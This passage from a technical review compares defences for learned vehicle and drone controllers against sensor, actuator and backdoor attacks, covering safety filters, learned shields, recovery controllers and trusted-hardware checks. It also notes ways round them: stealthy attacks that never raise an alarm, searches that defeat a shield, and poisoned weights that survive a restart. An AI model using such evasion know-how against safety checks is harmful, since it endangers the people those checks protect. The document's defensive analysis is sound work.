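These calculations only protect the car if the filter knows the real gap. Suppose that an attacker adds e metres to the measured distance, and the network and the filter both use that measurement. A filter that brakes at the last moment then brakes e metres too late, and the car hits the obstacle at a speed of

√(2be).

A five-metre error leads to an impact at 7.7 m/s, or 28 km/h. If the sensor reports 40 metres when the real gap is 15, the filter allows throttle commands until the crash.

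The defence therefore depends on a measurement that the attack on the network does not falsify. For example, engineers could wire a radar directly to the filter. A patch that makes the camera network command acceleration would not change the distance the radar measures, and neither would a backdoor in the network's weights. Adding sensors is not enough if one attack fools them all, as Cao and colleagues' altered traffic cone did with camera and lidar.

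This condition is awkward for a network that maps pixels to commands, because the developer would have to add back a small perception stage for the filter.

Lin, Chong and Murguia (2022), in *Plug-and-Play Secondary Control for Safety of LTI Systems under Attacks*, build independent sensing into a second controller that runs alongside the main one. It uses only sensors and actuators that engineers can secure locally, and it adds its output to the main controller's:

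u = u_main + E·u_second,

where E selects the actuators it may use. The design looks for a set of states that the plant cannot leave as long as the false sensor and actuator signals stay below a certain size. Lin and colleagues justify that limit by arguing that attackers have finite resources and want to avoid detection. But the proof also requires the plant and the main controller to follow linear equations, so it does not directly cover a neural network.

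Tan and colleagues' secure safety filter assumes that at most s of p sensors give false readings, but does not need to know which ones. It checks, for every group of p − s sensors, whether the recent readings fit the vehicle's physics within the limits of normal noise. If they do, the state they imply is plausible. The filter then chooses the command closest to the controller's that is safe for all plausible states.

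If three distance sensors read 40, 15 and 15 metres and at most one is false, only 15 metres is plausible. With only two sensors, reading 40 and 15 metres, both distances are plausible. The filter then has to issue a command that is safe at 15 metres, even if that reading is the false one.

The number of possible combinations of false readings grows quickly, from 28 when two of eight readings are false to 15,504 when five of 20 are. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation by using conservative bounds instead of fully reconstructing the state, so the filter may intervene more than necessary.

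In simulations and experiments with a real drone, the secure safety filter kept the drone safe during sensor attacks. However, the guarantee holds only if some command is safe for every plausible state, which is hard to verify in advance. When no such command existed, the filter commanded the drone to stop moving. Hovering is a good fallback inside a fenced test area, but an aeroplane cannot hover, and a car that stops on a motorway creates a new danger. Attackers can also target the safety filter.

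### Shields for black-box controllers

A filter of this kind needs a model of the plant. Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tried to do without one in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, treating both the controller and the plant as black boxes. Their shield uses a learned detector to classify the current state as safe or unsafe. If the state is unsafe, a learned auxiliary network replaces the original controller until the detector classifies the state as safe again.

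To train the detector, the researchers first used Bayesian optimisation to search for small changes of state that would lead to failure. For example, a bump in the ground might shift a robot slightly, or turbulence might tilt an aircraft. They then labelled the states in failed and successful runs. They trained the auxiliary network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for returning to states that the detector classified as safe and for keeping a margin from the safety limits.

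The table shows results for five simulated systems. The last column comes from a new search against the controller with its shield in place.

| System | Runs made unsafe by the first search | Attacks prevented by the shield | Reduction in unsafe states found by the new search |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 navigation | 2.6% | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| Line of eight cars | 4.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Four-legged robot (SAC controller) | 14.8% | 96.0% | 94.0% |
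| Hopping robot (PPO controller) | 5.3% | 97.8% | 28.0% |
| Humanoid robot | 2.0% | 91.9% | 22.9% |

The humanoid's shield prevented 91.9% of attacks on the original controller, but the new search found 77% as many unsafe states as before. An attacker who can study the shield may therefore get around much of its protection, though the F-16 result is far more robust.

The shield had little effect on performance in normal use, changing it by 5.78% on average. But Xiong and colleagues offer no verifiable guarantee, because some states are unrecoverable and either learned stage may fail in unfamiliar ones. Their attacks also moved the simulated machine itself, so the detector received the machine's true state. The results do not show what would happen if an attacker falsified the detector's input.

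Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, replaces the learned auxiliary network with a simple linear backup controller. The method predicts what would happen if the system followed the network's command for one update and the backup controller's for up to N more. If the system would stay safe and reach a set of states in which the backup controller can keep it indefinitely, the present state counts as recoverable. The shield is then

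π_shield(x) = π_net(x) if x is recoverable with probability at least 1 − ε_t, and π_backup(x) otherwise.

The predictions come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that learns the system's motion from experience and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. If the permitted risks ε_t add up to ε over a run, the probability of staying safe throughout is at least 1 − ε. To keep the total risk below 1% over the 72,000 updates in an hour of driving, the shield could allow a risk of only about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ per update.

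The paper reports no safety violations on a set of continuous control tasks. Its guarantee improves on the 2020 shield, but it holds only if a suitable backup controller is available from the start and the sensor noise is random with a known spread. The guarantee does not cover sensor attacks, because an attacker chooses the false readings deliberately.

### Correcting the steering path

None of these filters helps against an attacker who alters the command after filtering. Yuting Wu and colleagues designed their path correction system for such action-space attacks. It keeps the modular agent's ordinary feedback controller and adds a second correction loop, trained by reinforcement learning against simulated attacks.

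The learned loop switches on only when a physics-based detector raises an alarm. In the same CARLA freeway setting as the earlier attacks, the system reduced the car's deviation from its path under attack by up to 78%.

Leaving the loop off in normal driving avoids the main drawback of adversarial training, which made the end-to-end agent perform worse when nobody was attacking it. It also makes sense to turn the loop on only after an alarm, because the ordinary controller already handles smaller disturbances well. However, a false alarm would add unnecessary steering corrections.

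The correction loop relies on the planned path and the motion measurements. If an attacker falsified those too, the loop might steer towards the wrong place. It also needs enough control over the steering to outweigh the disturbance, which is realistic only while the attacker can bias the command but not replace it. An end-to-end controller that outputs waypoints could probably use a similar loop, but the paper applied it to a modular agent.

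### Recovery after an alarm

After a detector raises an alarm, the system still has to get out of danger. In *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define recovery as returning the physical system to a target condition, such as a car standing still on the hard shoulder. They found 30 papers on recovery from 2014 to 2023, far fewer than on detection.

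Software can go back to an earlier saved state, but a moving car cannot. One group of methods therefore stores recent measurements and commands, goes back to the last estimate from before the attack, and calculates forwards:

x̂_{t+1} = A·x̂_t + B·u_t.

Here x̂ is the estimated state, A describes how the system moves on its own, and B describes the effect of the command u. The car can then steer by this estimate and ignore the suspect sensor. If the detector takes so long that all the stored measurements were made after the attack began, the car has no reliable measurement to go back to.

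The calculation works better for the car's own movement than for its surroundings, because it has no information about what other drivers have done since the last trusted measurement.

A system can also estimate the missing value from other sensors. The four wheels of a car on a straight road should turn at about the same speed, so the software can give less weight to one that disagrees. Different instruments can substitute for each other too, since camera, radar and lidar can all provide the distance to an obstacle. Pengyuan Lu and colleagues describe a method that can reconstruct the state of a linear system if no more than

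⌈p/2 − 1⌉

of its p sensors are false, which means two out of five or one out of four. The computation becomes expensive close to that limit.

A recovery controller with a usable estimate can plan a way back to safety. It looks for the commands u_0 to u_T that minimise a cost J. The predicted states must follow the system's equations of motion and all be safe, and the last must lie in the target set. A further condition can require the system to stay in that set for a while. Researchers have tested this approach on models of vehicle steering, aircraft pitch and a quadrotor, using sensor data that they shifted, delayed or replayed.

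The time T is only part of the deadline, because detection and switching also use up time. In the braking example, a car with a gap of 30 metres has

(30 − 21.3) / 16 ≈ 0.54 seconds

before it must brake fully. An alarm after 0.45 seconds, as in the earlier example of a detector with a short window, would leave 0.09 seconds to switch controllers. *A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) shows a missed deadline in a simulation of three connected subsystems under simultaneous attack. Two had recovery times of 0.0116 seconds, but the third needed 0.140 seconds and failed to recover. The average temperature then fell below its safe limit.

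Another approach, the simplex architecture, pairs the complex controller with a simple, verified one. After an alarm, the simple controller keeps the system stable while the complex controller restarts. Because a physical system takes time to become unsafe, engineers can calculate how long a restart may take. Restarting works well against malware that exists only in working memory. However, a restarted controller would reload any poisoned weights, and an adversarial patch beside the road would still be in view. In either case, the simple controller would have to finish the manoeuvre.

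A system can also be exposed to further attacks while it is recovering. *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (2025) therefore searches for recovery strategies that avoid paths where this would happen. By the same reasoning, a car whose steering signal is under attack might do better to brake in its lane than to steer for the hard shoulder.

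### Trusted hardware for the check

A filter or recovery controller is of little use if malware can rewrite it. *CyFence* (Longari, Pozone et al., 2025) protects its check on the main controller with a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor whose memory ordinary software cannot access. CyFence receives the sensor data there before passing them to the controller, then checks the controller's output and starts a recovery procedure if necessary. The main controller stays outside because a small protected program is easier to verify. Longari and colleagues note that this separation matters particularly when the controller uses machine learning.

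They tested the design on a simulated anti-lock braking system, which controls how much a wheel slips. The check requires the result to stay within

setpoint ± e^(−ω_n·ξ·t),

where the setpoint is the desired slip, t is the time since braking began, and ω_n and ξ describe how quickly the control loop settles. If ω_n·ξ were 5 per second, the check would tolerate an error of 0.61 after a tenth of a second and 0.08 after half a second. It can therefore catch a large error early, but takes longer to notice a small one.

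The simulated car normally took 62.87 metres to slow from 35 to 5 m/s. When an attacker changed the slip setpoint from 0.12 to 0.9, this distance grew by 27.81 metres. CyFence detected the attack after 0.176 seconds and switched to an unmodified controller, which limited the increase to 0.99 metres. CyFence took 0.88 seconds to detect a change of the setpoint to 0.1, but that change added only 0.76 metres even without CyFence.

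On a small development board, the check and the switches in and out of protected memory took 27 microseconds with a precomputed table, or 502 microseconds without one. The braking loop allows 5,000 microseconds, so the overhead is 0.5% or 10% of the available time. Longari and colleagues call both negligible. That is fair for the first, but the second could be a problem for a controller that already runs close to its deadline.

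CyFence assumes that data arriving over the car's network are genuine, so it does not protect against a forged wheel speed. Its limits also come from the theory of a linear controller with a known setpoint, which an end-to-end driving network does not have. To protect such a network, engineers could instead put a safety filter in the trusted environment and connect a dedicated sensor directly to it.

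### What each defence must trust

Each of these defences moves trust from the learned controller to something else, and the costs arise at different times.

| Defence | What it must trust | Cost in normal operation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety filter | Its measurements, its model of motion and the link to the actuators | Limits commands near the edge of the safe set |
| Secondary controller (Lin and colleagues) | Secured sensors and actuators, and a limit on the attack's size | Runs all the time and alters ordinary control |
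| Secure safety filter (Tan and colleagues) | That enough sensors are honest, though not which ones | More computation and more cautious commands |
| Learned shield (Xiong and colleagues) | The measured state and two trained networks | Average performance change of 5.78% |
| Recovery-based shield (Goodall) | The backup controller, the learned model and random noise | Predicts several steps ahead at every update |
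| Path correction system (Wu and colleagues) | The planned path, motion sensors and detector | Runs the detector; unneeded steering after false alarms |
| Recovery from stored data (Lu and colleagues) | The detector, the model and data from before the attack | Stores recent data; unneeded recovery after false alarms |
| CyFence (Longari and colleagues) | The protected memory and incoming sensor data | 27 or 502 microseconds per loop |

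Defences that act only after an alarm interfere least with normal driving, but a stealthy attack like the one Khazraei and colleagues describe may never trigger one. A filter that checks every command needs no alarm, and with an accurate independent measurement of the gap, it can stop the car even if the attack leaves no statistical trace in the other sensors. The filter somewhat restricts the controller near the edge of the safe set, but for a car the need for an extra sensor is probably the bigger drawback.

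The choice of defense also depends on where the attacker gets in. A filter with its own radar is well suited to countering a camera patch or a backdoor, while CyFence is well suited to countering malware that changes a conventional controller. If the attacker interferes with the steering signal, the check would have to be in the steering unit, after the last point the attacker can reach, or the car would need a correction loop that responds to its actual movement.
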